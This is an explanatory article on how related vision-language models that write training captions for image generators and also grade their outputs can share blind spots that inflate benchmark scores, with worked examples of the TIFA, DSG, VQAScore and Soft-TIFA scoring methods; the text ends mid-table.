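# Shared blind spots when vision-language models caption training images and grade generated ones

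## How can related models write the training captions and grade the results?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image are two examples. Developers train a generator on an enormous collection of images paired with text, then measure how faithfully it follows new prompts. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and produce text, now do much of the work in both steps. A VLM used as a captioner writes the training text, and a VLM used as a judge decides whether a generated picture matches its prompt. The captioner and judge are often closely related, and in some projects they may be the same model.

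Related models may make the same mistakes. If the captioner and the judge both misread some kind of image, the generator can learn the error from its captions, and the judge can accept it in the generated images. The benchmark score then rises more than the generator's skill does.

### What a generator learns from a caption

Most current generators learn by removing noise. *Z-Image* (2025), the technical report on a generator from Alibaba, gives a typical recipe. Call the training image x₁ and a field of random noise x₀. The developers blend the two in proportion t, so that xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, and feed the blend to the generator u together with y, a numerical encoding of the caption. Training adjusts u to make the following quantity small, on average over many images, noise fields and values of t:

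‖u(xₜ, y, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The target, x₁ − x₀, depends only on the image and the noise. The generator receives the caption, y, as a hint about which image lies under the noise, but no term in the loss checks whether the caption matches the image. When a caption calls a blue cup red, training pushes the generator towards drawing blue cups for the word "red". One such error has little effect among billions of pairs, but the generator learns errors that the captioner makes every time.

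The text encoder produces y. The Z-Image and Qwen-Image teams each used an existing model as the encoder and left it unchanged during training. The encoder also processes every later prompt, so it is a third place where a model related to the judge can be used.

A VLM has three parts, which *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from Alibaba. An image encoder converts patches of the picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network translates those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them like any other part of its text and writes an answer piece by piece. The same VLM can therefore caption ("Describe this image") or judge ("Does this image show a mug to the left of a laptop?") if only the instruction changes. In both jobs, a detail that the image encoder drops cannot reach the language model, which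 may fill the gap with whatever is usual in such scenes.

### From web text to VLM captions

Until 2023 the text paired with most training images came from the web, often from alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to an image. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues explained why models learned so little from that text. The people who write it name the main subject but leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any words visible in the picture. Some of the text has almost nothing to do with the image. In one of their examples, the text for a photograph of a white bathtub is "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

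They addressed this by writing new text for every image, a practice now called recaptioning. They built a captioner from a language model that receives a summary of the image from CLIP, a model that gives matching images and texts similar numerical codes. At first the captioner tended to leave out details, as the web text had. They fine-tuned one version on short captions of the main subject and another on long captions that also covered surroundings, visible text, style and colour.

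They then trained otherwise identical generators on web text, on 95% short synthetic captions and on 95% long ones. They compared the results by CLIP score, which measures how close an image's embedding is to a text's. The generators trained with synthetic captions did slightly better when the test prompts were ordinary captions, and much better when the prompts were long synthetic ones. There was some overlap between training and measurement from the start. The captioner had written the prompts for the test that showed the larger gain. It also received its images through CLIP, and a CLIP model did the scoring. Human raters later preferred DALL-E 3 to its rivals on prompt following, although that model had other improvements besides its captions.

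Betker and colleagues trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original text. They kept some original text because patterns in a captioner's output, even in punctuation and length, can become biases in the generator and are hard to spot beforehand.

Other developers soon adopted the recipe. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, list LLaVA as the captioner for the generator PixArt-α, Share-Captioner for PixArt-Σ and CogVLM for Stable Diffusion 3. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes VLM captions as the industry standard. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, have released captions for about 490 million images, all generated by one captioner, Qwen3.5-35B. Any tendency in that captioner's output can now pass to every generator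 trained on the collection. In *CAPEval* (2026), generator scores on the GenEval benchmark ranged from 58.4 to 71.6 out of 100 depending on which captioner produced the captions.

VLM captions also contain errors. Yu and colleagues distinguish omission, where the caption leaves out something in the picture, from hallucination, where it describes something absent or describes something incorrectly. They used GPT-4o, itself a VLM, to check samples of 1,000 images, and estimated that 17% of the objects in LLaVA's captions did not exist in the picture. The figure was 20% for Share-Captioner's captions and 19% for the original short texts.

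### One photograph, from caption to score

A captioner that tends to swap left and right might label a photograph of a mug to the left of a laptop "a mug to the right of a laptop". A generator trained on that pair and thousands with the same fault would learn to put objects on the left when the prompt specifies the right. If a benchmark later included the prompt "a mug to the right of a laptop", the generator would draw the mug on the left.

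The judge now receives the new picture and the prompt, which is usually turned into questions. The methods TIFA and DSG break the prompt into several small questions, while VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), puts the whole prompt into a single yes-or-no question. If the judge swaps left and right just as the captioner did, its answer is yes, although a person looking at the picture would say no.

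Betker and colleagues reported that DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", and they blamed their captioner, which was also unreliable about placement. They did not confirm this by training a second generator on corrected captions, and they did not show a judge overlooking the error. They did find that their own judge, GPT-V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images), was no better than chance at counting, and they brought in human raters for better coverage.

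Prompt fidelity is the share of images that careful people would say show what the prompt asks for. For the swapped mugs it is zero, even if the judge's score is 100%. The score's inflation is the score minus the fidelity, in percentage points, and it can be negative. Human judgments are also imperfect. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three annotators look at each image and used the majority's answer; all three agreed on 85.1% of the items.

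A shared blind spot is a kind of image content that the captioner and the judge misread in the same way. Two models that both guess at left and right are weak, but they don't share a blind spot, because the generator learns no consistent error from the captions and the judge fails about half of the images in which left and right are swapped.

Two models' errors are correlated when both models fail on the same items more often than their separate error rates predict. If each model misreads 10% of images and their errors are unrelated, both should misread about 1% of the images. If both misread 6%, their errors are correlated. A shared blind spot produces this pattern, but so do images that any model would find hard, such as crowded shelves of small objects, so correlation alone does not prove that the errors have a common origin.

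### Who captions and who judges in practice

A benchmark normally comes with its judge, so a developer who reports the score takes on that judge as well. GenEval, which tests objects, colours, counts and positions, uses an object detector together with CLIP, as Kamath and colleagues describe. They list Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image among the many generators whose developers relied on it. Newer benchmarks lean on VLMs. *i1* (2026), a report on an openly documented generator, uses three benchmarks, including the popular DPG-Bench, and all three have VLMs as judges. In *OneIG-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o writes the questions about each prompt and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, trained a judge of their own, Q-Judger, from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with labels from 80 professional annotators. (The figures before the B give a model's size in billions of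 parameters.)

Developers disclose less about captioners. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-VL as an example captioner and reports that some web captions stayed in the training mix. *Z-Image* describes an in-house Z-Captioner at length without naming the model it is built on. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes four types of caption without naming the model that writes them.

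| Generator | Captioner | Text encoder | Judge behind reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI, 2023) | In-house, with CLIP image input | T5 | CLIP, GPT-V and BLIP-VQA; human raters |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (Stability AI, 2024) | CogVLM | CLIP, among others | GenEval: detector plus CLIP |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba, 2025) | Qwen-VL captioner, "e.g., Qwen2.5-VL" | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | OneIG-Bench: Qwen2.5-VL-7B; GenEval: detector plus CLIP; DPG-Bench: a VLM; human votes |
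| Z-Image (Alibaba, 2025) | Z-Captioner; underlying model undisclosed | Qwen3-4B | Human votes, alongside automatic benchmarks |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (Alibaba, 2026) | Undisclosed | Qwen3-VL | Human votes on LMArena; Q-Judger (Qwen3.6-27B) in Qwen-Image-Bench |

Qwen-Image is the case where these models are most closely related. The OneIG-Bench judge has the same name and size as Qwen-Image's text encoder, and the captioner comes from the same line of models. Qwen-Image ranked first overall in English on that benchmark and first for following English prompts, scoring 0.882 against 0.857 for the runner-up, Google's Imagen 4. It placed third of six on AI Arena, a voting site that Alibaba built, where people compare anonymous pairs of images. Inflated benchmark scores could explain the difference, but so could the tests' different prompts and the fact that people vote for beauty as well as accuracy.

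The overlap could have arisen without anyone planning it. The OneIG-Bench team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company StepFun, picked a capable VLM that anyone can download, and generator developers presumably choose such models for the same reasons. *OmniGen2* (2025), for instance, describes a generator that relies on Qwen2.5-VL-3B for visual understanding, and it too reports OneIG-Bench scores.

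A judge model does not necessarily rank a generator from its own family first, either. Q-Judger ranked 18 generators and put OpenAI's GPT Image 2 first and Alibaba's own Qwen Image 2.0 Pro fifth. This is evidence against strong favouritism, but a smaller bias could still have raised the Qwen model from sixth or seventh place. Other developers have also begun to use Q-Judger. For example, *WeLM-Image* (November 2026) reports scores on both Qwen-Image-Bench and DPG-Bench.

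### Four degrees of relation

Captioner and judge can stand in any of four relations:

- They can be the same model, down to the trained weights. Qwen-Image on OneIG-Bench may qualify, but the developers give Qwen2.5-VL only as an example of their captioner and do not state its size.
- They can belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, components or earlier versions. Oh and colleagues wrote captions with Qwen3.5-35B and checked them against the images with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.
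- They can belong to different families and still share a component or training data. Two VLMs may contain the same image encoder, or one may have learned from the other's output. Li and colleagues point to UniGenBench++, a benchmark whose developers used answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 as supervision, and they argue that the resulting scores inherit Gemini's biases.
- They can have no known link. As a second check on their Qwen captions, Oh and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4, which they describe as independently trained. "Known" is a real qualification here, since few developers publish their full training data and two unconnected teams may have collected the same web pages.

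These degrees describe where models come from, which is easier to find out than which images they get wrong. A newer model from the captioner's family may no longer have the captioner's fault, while an unrelated model may have it too. It is therefore unclear when the scores in the table overstate prompt fidelity, and by how much. It is also unclear how someone could check that the judge is independent of the captioner, given how little developers disclose about either.

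## How do TIFA, DSG and VQAScore turn an image into a score?

How much a judge's mistake adds to a score depends on what the judge is asked and how its answers are turned into a number. TIFA, DSG, VQAScore and the newer Soft-TIFA each give an image a score between 0 and 1, and a benchmark reports the average over its prompts. All four were attempts to improve on CLIPScore. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* points out that CLIP can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The four methods instead ask a VLM questions about the image. The prompt "three red cups left of a dog" can serve as an example for all of them.

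### TIFA

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write the questions. GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt (here *three*, *red*, *cups*, *left of* and *dog*), sorts them into categories such as colour and counting, and writes two questions about each. For "three", these might be "Are there three cups?", with the expected answer "yes", and "How many cups are there?", with the choices 1 to 4 and the expected answer 3.

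Another language model, UnifiedQA, then filters the questions. It answers each one from the prompt alone, once with the answer choices and once without. TIFA keeps a question only if the first answer is the same as GPT-3's and the second shares enough words with GPT-3's. Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the remaining questions, and these reviewers found only 7 unreasonable.

The judge comes last. It receives the picture and the N remaining questions, and the score is the share of its answers Âᵢ that match the expected answers Aᵢ:

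TIFA = (1/N) · Σ 1[Âᵢ = Aᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Most of the VLMs that Hu and colleagues tried were not trained on multiple-choice questions, so they gave free-form answers and a small text model picked the choice closest in meaning. A TIFA score can therefore depend on four models, one each to write the questions, filter them, answer them and match the answers to the choices.

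### DSG

In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found problems with both the questions and the answers in this approach. Some questions overlap, so one fact counts twice, and some ask about two facts at once. The judge's answers can also contradict each other. In one example, it answered no when asked whether a picture contained a car, then yes when asked whether the car was playing soccer.

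DSG has a language model (PaLM 2 in the main experiments) split the prompt into its smallest facts, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and list which questions depend on which. For the example prompt the result would be:

1. Are there cups?
2. Is there a dog?
3. Are there three cups? (depends on 1)
4. Are the cups red? (depends on 1)
5. Are the cups left of the dog? (depends on 1 and 2)

If the judge answers "no" to a question, every question that depends on it also counts as "no". With aᵢ = 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is

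DSG = (1/N) · Σ aᵢ · Πₚ aₚ

where p runs over all the questions on which question i depends. DSG has no filter, so the language model's choice of facts and dependencies stands. That choice seems to be good. On a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions asked about a single fact, against 78.5% of TIFA's, and that 97.5% were free of duplication, against 65.4%.

The dependency rule makes a large difference to individual answers. When Cho and colleagues used Google's PaLI as the judge, 73.8% of the answers matched people's with the rule and 65.2% without it. The correlation between the DSG score and people's overall ratings hardly changed, at 0.571 with the rule and 0.570 without it, so a correlation of this kind can evidently fail to reflect many wrong answers.

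### VQAScore

VQAScore has no question writer and no filter. It inserts the whole prompt into a fixed sentence: "Does this figure show 'three red cups left of a dog'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the judge assigns to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

The argument for asking a single question is that language models split complicated prompts badly. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG produced "is the someone talking angrily?", which nobody could answer without knowing which person "the someone" refers to.

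A probability can show doubt that a bare "yes" hides. In a test on Winoground, a set of deliberately confusing image and caption pairs, the VLM LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was "no". A model with that bias may still give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a correct picture and 0.6 for a wrong one, and VQAScore keeps the difference. However, the score doesn't show which part of the prompt the model judged to be missing.

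### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas for their benchmark GenEval 2. Its prompts come from templates, so templates can also supply the questions, one per element, and no language model has to write or filter anything. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives a probability pᵢ for each expected answer. There are two ways to average them:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

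The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that the generator drew correctly. The geometric mean is closer to a test of whether the whole picture is right, because one probability near zero pulls down the product. Kamath and colleagues show a picture that the generator Flux.1-dev made from the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The judge marked both counts wrong and the other five elements right. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

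### What one wrong answer does

Suppose a generator draws three red cups to the right of the dog instead of the left. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the judge gives the expected answer 0.98 for the cups, 0.98 for the dog, 0.90 for the number, 0.95 for the colour and 0.01 for "left of the dog". The last probability is correctly low, since the cups are on the other side. For the whole prompt, the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05. TIFA has ten questions, two per element, and the judge's answers match the expected ones on all but the two about position.

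If the judge confuses left and right, the probability for "left of the dog" becomes 0.99, both of TIFA's position questions get the expected answer, and the probability of "Yes" for the whole prompt becomes 0.95.

| Method | Judge reads the position correctly | Judge confuses left and right | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| DSG | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| VQAScore | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
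| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The picture is wrong, so its prompt fidelity is zero throughout. VQAScore and the geometric mean separate it most clearly from a correct picture, but their scores also rise most when the judge errs. After the error, all the methods give it the same score as a correct picture, because no averaging rule can recover a fact that the judge has confidently misread.

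The VQAScore row also assumes that a judge who gets the short question about position right would get VQAScore's longer question right too, and likewise for wrong answers. A judge could, however, get only one of them right.

The 0.80 for a wrong picture in the middle column is also easy to mistake for inflation. The judge made no error, because TIFA and DSG measure the share of elements present, and the picture has four of the five. Measuring how much the judge adds to such a score requires comparing its answers with people's answers to the same questions.

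A judge's mistake about an object changes DSG's score much more than TIFA's, because the DSG rule that prevents contradictory answers also fails every question that depends on the object. Suppose the prompt asked for cups, but the picture shows three red bowls left of a dog. If the judge recognises the bowls, it answers "no" to the question about cups, the three dependent questions also fail, and the DSG score is 0.20. If it mistakes the bowls for cups, the score is 1.00. TIFA has no dependency rule, so if the judge answers the remaining questions as expected in both cases, the same mistake only raises its score from 0.80 to 1.00.

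### Questions that expect "yes"

Only the judge takes the image as input, so a blind spot for some kind of image content can enter the score only through the judge's answers. The question writer and the filter work from the prompt, and every generator gets the same questions. Mistakes in the questions still matter, because omitting one about position favors a generator that is bad at positions.

How the questions are written can make such errors harder to notice. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) examined the questions that a language model wrote for TIFA, DSG and a similar method, VPEval. On captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, "yes" was the expected answer to 99.7% of TIFA's yes-or-no questions and to all of DSG's. The first option was correct in 94% of TIFA's multiple-choice questions. A program that always answered "yes" would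 therefore get a perfect DSG score without using the images, and VLMs are known to favor answering "yes".

Ross and colleagues then replaced the VLM with Flan-T5-XL, a language model that never received the picture. Its scores were only slightly lower than those from a VLM that saw it. On COCO, scores also fell as the number of questions rose, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.97. Ross and colleagues suggest that the question writer alone may supply enough information to predict the score.

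That conclusion seems too strong. When Ross and colleagues paired each prompt with a random image, the scores dropped sharply, so the judges did use the pictures. A model that never sees the image must give every generator the same score for the same prompt, so it can't be used to compare them. Longer prompts produce more questions and are harder to draw, so even a good method would show some negative correlation. The experiments do show that a high score is weak evidence of a good picture, because a model can get much of that score from the text.

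Ross and colleagues also describe how biases in the two models could reinforce each other. If the question-writing model often generates questions about bears for which the expected answer is "yes", and the judging model usually answers "yes" to questions about bears, the score will be high whatever the image contains. They offer this as an extreme toy example and did not measure the effect.

### How closely the scores agree with people

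Hu and colleagues validated TIFA on 800 images, which five generators made from 160 prompts. Two people rated each image from 1 to 5. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 when they are identical. TIFA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.60 when the judge was a VLM called mPLUG and 0.49 when it was the weakest of the five judges, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. People also answered 1,029 of the questions, and mPLUG gave the same answer 84.5% of the time.

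Cho and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.57 for DSG on the same 160 prompts, against 0.43 for TIFA, with PaLI as the judge for both. They then collected people's answers to every DSG question about 3,180 images from three generators. PaLI's agreement with people varied a great deal with the kind of question:

- 83.6% for colour
- 78.3% for spatial relations
- 67.4% for counting
- 13.7% for written text, where PaLI said "yes" almost whenever the picture contained any text at all

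The early evidence for VQAScore came largely from Winoground. Each pair of captions in Winoground uses the same words in a different order, and a method must match both images to both captions. People succeed on 85.5% of the pairs, and random guessing succeeds on 16.7%. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, VQAScore scored 29.8%, while TIFA and DSG each scored 15.5%, slightly worse than guessing. VQAScore scored 46.0% with CLIP-FlanT5, a judge built for the purpose.

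*GenAI-Bench* (2024) followed with 38,400 human ratings of images and videos made from 1,600 prompts by designers. It measures how often a method and the raters agree on which of two images fits its prompt better, or that they are tied. VQAScore agreed with the raters on 64.1% of the image pairs, compared with 54.6% for DSG using the same judge and 50.8% for CLIPScore. *GenAI-Bench* also reports that VQAScore is weak on fine visual details.

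The most recent comparison is in GenEval 2. Kamath and colleagues had annotators mark every element in images from eight generators, covering half of the benchmark's 800 prompts, and counted an image as correct only if all its elements were. They summarised how well each method's scores agreed with these judgments as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

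| Judge | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

The geometric version of Soft-TIFA agrees best with people when the judge is any of the Qwen models, but VQAScore agrees best when the judge is GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of method, since VQAScore gains more than five points when Qwen3-VL replaces Qwen2-VL. With a fixed judge, VQAScore agrees less well with people on generators released after that judge. The comparison also favors Soft-TIFA because its questions come from the same templates as the prompts.

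### Easy images and changeable rankings

These validations may overstate how well the methods work. Images from both weak and strong generators allow many easy comparisons, such as a picture missing the dog in the prompt against one that follows the whole prompt. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) built a harder test in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*. They collected 165 prompts with about 17 images each, sorted the images by number of errors, and checked whether each method's scores fell as errors increased.

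CLIPScore reached a rank correlation of 0.69 on errors that generators had really made. TIFA reached 0.70 and DSG 0.73 with GPT-4V, the strongest judge in the test, but DSG reached only 0.58 with mPLUG. So most of the advantage over CLIPScore disappeared once the images differed by a few specific errors. Saxon and colleagues did not test VQAScore. Today's VLMs are much better than those of 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but the objection to validating on easy images still applies.

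Human rankings of image generators can also change with the prompts and the way people are asked to rate. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 annotations of images from four generators, using two sets of about 1,000 prompts and four rating methods. SDXL had the highest average rating on one set of prompts and Muse on the other. On the first set, the worst generator was Imagen when people rated images on a scale, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they answered DSG's questions.

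Some of these differences were noise. A significance test showed no significant difference between SDXL and Muse on the set where SDXL had seemed to lead. The conflicts also became rarer when Wiles and colleagues kept only prompts on which annotators largely agreed, though these may be the easier ones. The performance of the automatic methods varied just as much from one setting to another. A correlation from one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform on a new benchmark.

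### Why average agreement can hide an error on one generator

Suppose a judge passes or fails 800 images, 100 from each of eight generators, and agrees with people on 94% of them, so it makes 48 mistakes. If each generator has three images wrongly passed and three wrongly failed, no generator's score changes. If the judge instead makes all 48 mistakes by wrongly passing images from one generator, that generator's score is 48 points too high and the others are exact, although average agreement is still 94%.

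A shared blind spot would produce the second pattern, or a milder form of it, because only generators that had learned the captioner's error would make the images that the judge misreads.

Cho and colleagues' data contain a real case of uneven errors, though nothing links it to captions. PaLI's overall scores were far too high, at 80.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 compared with 59.1% from people's answers, but both ranked Stable Diffusion last of the three generators. Cho and colleagues concluded that such models can compare generators on the more concrete kinds of content.

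On 100 prompts that described human poses ("torso is leaning to the left"), however, PaLI gave Stable Diffusion 89.6% and a version of Google's Imagen 89.3%, while people gave them 59.5% and 73.1%. PaLI's score was 30 points higher than the human score for Stable Diffusion and 16 points higher for Imagen, so the gap of nearly 14 points in the human scores disappeared.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a method with a high AUROC can still give scores that are too high or too low. In GenEval 2, the geometric Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.5%, but it gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6%, while people accepted 31.0% of its pictures. For Qwen-Image the figures were 33.8% and 26.8%. The excess was about 14 points for Gemini and 7 for Qwen-Image. Part of it comes from the geometric mean rather than the judge, because the mean gives partial credit to pictures with a single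 error, as the cups showed. Judges can also be too strict. On verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA gave four leading generators an average of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%.

Hu and colleagues examined the questions on which mPLUG's answer differed from the expected one and found that the image generator was at fault in more than three quarters of cases. This is one of the more reassuring findings about TIFA, but it leaves out the errors that matter most here. When mPLUG wrongly accepts an image, its answer matches the expected one, so the analysis excluded those cases.

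The choice of generators also limited that study. It used minDALL-E, VQ-Diffusion and three early versions of Stable Diffusion, all released before VLM captions became the standard training text. Even perfect agreement on their images could not have shown how a judge treats a generator trained on captions from a related model. *GenAI-Bench* and GenEval 2 include such generators, such as DALL-E 3 and Qwen-Image, but pooling them with the others in one agreement figure can still hide how the judge treats them.

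## How do a captioner's mistakes reach the generator?

Some caption errors don't carry over to the generator. A captioner can leave a detail out, get it wrong at random, or get it wrong in the same way for every image of a certain kind. All three lower the captioner's accuracy, but the generator learns something different from each.

### Omissions, random errors and systematic errors

When a captioner omits a feature, its captions give the generator no signal about that feature. If no caption mentions where the cup is, the generator still learns to draw cups on both sides of a table, but it doesn't learn which words go with which side. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an openly released generator, gives this as a reason to plan captions around what users will ask for. Rewriting a prompt or generating more images can't recover what the captions never described.

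Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Alphabet*, tested this on text-to-video generators. Their training clips show coloured letters moving across a black background. A program draws the clips, so each has a perfectly accurate caption that the researchers can damage by a known amount. When they removed all mention of colour, the generators favoured some colours over others, although all ten were equally common in the clips. The favoured colours differed between runs. Removing the direction of movement had almost no effect, because the captions still gave each letter's start and end positions. So omitting a fact does little harm if the rest of the caption implies it.

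Random errors give the generator conflicting examples, which weaken the link between a word and what it describes but don't reverse it. If the captioner swaps left and right at random in one image out of ten, the word "left" still goes with a cup on the left nine times out of ten.

When a captioner makes a systematic error about one kind of image, the generator learns a wrong link between words and images of that kind. The caption of every new image of that kind repeats the error, and no other caption contradicts it. Yu and colleagues point out that even the best VLMs can make systematic errors about spatial relations and quantities, so a developer cannot rely on a stronger captioner to remove them.

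### A systematic error in 1,000 captions

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of a cup on a table. The cup is on the left in 500 and on the right in the other 500. In each group, 100 of the tables have a striped tablecloth. The captioner always writes "left" when the tablecloth is striped.

| Photograph | Number | Position in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the left, plain tablecloth | 400 | "left" |
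| Cup on the left, striped tablecloth | 100 | "left" |
| Cup on the right, plain tablecloth | 400 | "right" |
| Cup on the right, striped tablecloth | 100 | "left" (wrong) |

The captioner captions 900 of the 1,000 images correctly, and all 100 errors are among the 600 captions with the word "left". A generator that reproduces its training data will therefore put the cup on the correct side for 500/600, or 83.3%, of "left" prompts and for all "right" prompts. Its wrong images all show a right-hand cup on a striped tablecloth, the kind of image the captioner mislabels.

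If the captioner instead made the same number of errors without any pattern, 50 on each side, the generator would be correct for 90% of both "left" and "right" prompts. Its overall accuracy would also be 90%, close to the 91.7% in the first case, but only about a fifth of its wrong images would have a striped tablecloth.

The damage also depends on how common the requested content is. Let L and R be the shares of training images with the cup on the left and on the right, and let e be the share of right-hand images that the captioner mislabels. If it labels all the left-hand images correctly, the share of correct images for "left" prompts is

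L / (L + e·R)

With L = R = 0.5 and e = 0.2, this gives 83.3%. If only 100 of the 1,000 images showed the cup on the left, and the captioner still mislabelled a fifth of the other 900, 180 of the 280 "left" captions would be wrong and the generator would be right only 35.7% of the time. The same captioning fault does the most harm to prompts for unusual arrangements.

If the captions also mention the tablecloth, the error is concentrated in fewer prompts. For "a cup on the left of a striped tablecloth", 100 of the 200 training images with that caption are mislabeled, so the generator is correct half the time. No training image is captioned "a cup on the right of a striped tablecloth", so for that prompt the generator must combine what it learned about cups on the right with what it learned about stripes.

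### What the 83.3% assumes

The calculation assumes that the generator draws each kind of image as often as that kind appears with the caption, as a generator that minimised its training loss perfectly would. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are worded like the captions, that no other data show cups and that nobody tunes the generator afterwards. Real training breaks all of these assumptions to some degree.

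Most developers also use classifier-free guidance when they generate images. The generator makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. Roughly, this gives each image x the weight

p(x) · p(y | x)^w

where p(x) is how common the image is in the training data, p(y | x) is the chance that the captioner would give it the caption y, and w is the strength of the guidance. With w = 1 there is no guidance, and the generator reproduces its data.

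Under this formula, guidance removes most random errors. If the captioner writes "left" for 90% of left-hand cups and 10% of right-hand cups, the generator is right 90% of the time at w = 1 and 98.8% of the time at w = 2. However, guidance does not correct the errors caused by striped tablecloths. The captioner writes "left" for all of those images and for all real left-hand cups, so p(y | x) is 1 for both and the generator is right 83.3% of the time at any guidance strength.

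Mixing captions from two captioners helps if only one of them has the fault, and changes nothing if both do. Suppose a second captioner, without the fault, captions half of the images of each kind. Only 50 of the 550 "left" captions are then wrong, and the generator is right 90.9% of the time. Guidance can now help too, raising this to 95.2% at w = 2, because a right-hand cup on a striped tablecloth gets the caption "left" only half the time. Keeping 5% of the original web text, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3, would not help much, since web text seldom mentions positions.

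These figures follow from the assumptions, and real generators can do better or worse than the proportions in their captions. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by training 35 generators on the same 50,000 clips, varying the share of stated attributes that were correct and the share of true attributes that the captions mentioned. With complete and correct captions, the generators drew the right colour 95% of the time. When half of the stated attributes were wrong, they drew it 21% of the time, whereas a generator that reproduced its data would have done so about 50% of the time. Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement. In clips with several letters, the program checks the colour where each letter should be, so a misplaced letter can count as the wrong colour.

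By contrast, a generator trained on captions that omitted 30% of the attributes and gave wrong values for 30% of the rest got the direction of movement right 94% of the time, even without guidance. Direction had only four possible values in this test, and the captions gave other clues to it.

### How much wrong captions cost

Omissions and errors in captions both hurt the generators in *Moving Alphabet*, but errors hurt colour more. Colour accuracy was 39% when captions left out half of the attributes and 21% when half were wrong. Raising the share of wrong attributes from only 1% to 5% reduced the pixel-by-pixel match between the letters and the correct clip from 12.4 to 6.6 decibels, where higher is better. That drop is probably steeper than it would be for ordinary images, because these captions give exact coordinates and speeds, and one wrong value can put a letter in a completely different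 place.

An older experiment on photographs had broadly similar results. *Precision or Recall?* (Cheng, Patel and Yang, 2024) started from 8,012 images that human annotators had captioned in detail. A language model rewrote some of the sentences to make them partly false, and the researchers fine-tuned the generator PixArt-α on 20 versions of the captions, which differed in the share of correct sentences and in how many regions of the image they described. The generator averaged 0.320 on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for combining objects and attributes, after training on correct but short captions. It averaged 0.300 after training on captions that had false sentences throughout but described three extra regions.

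For spatial relations the order was reversed, with the long, false captions giving a score of 0.173 and the short, correct ones 0.151. This is probably because short captions rarely mention where things are, whereas a partly false description of a region may still get the position right. The usual advice to put correctness before detail is therefore less certain for spatial relations, one of the areas where captioners have the most trouble.

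In both experiments, a program or a language model introduced the errors by altering correct captions. Neither experiment included a captioner that consistently misread one kind of image, so both measured the harm from errors that mostly had no pattern.

### Generators trained with different captioners

Another approach is to have several real captioners describe the same images and train a generator on each set of captions. Yu and colleagues did this in December 2024 with 400,000 images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on the original short texts, LLaVA's captions and Share-Captioner's captions. Each generator received 200 prompts on each of four topics, and GPT-4o answered a yes-or-no question about whether each image matched.

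| Training text | Average words | Objects not in the picture | Position | Colour | Number | Other features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 18.8% | 27% | 43% | 19% | 57% | 36.5% |
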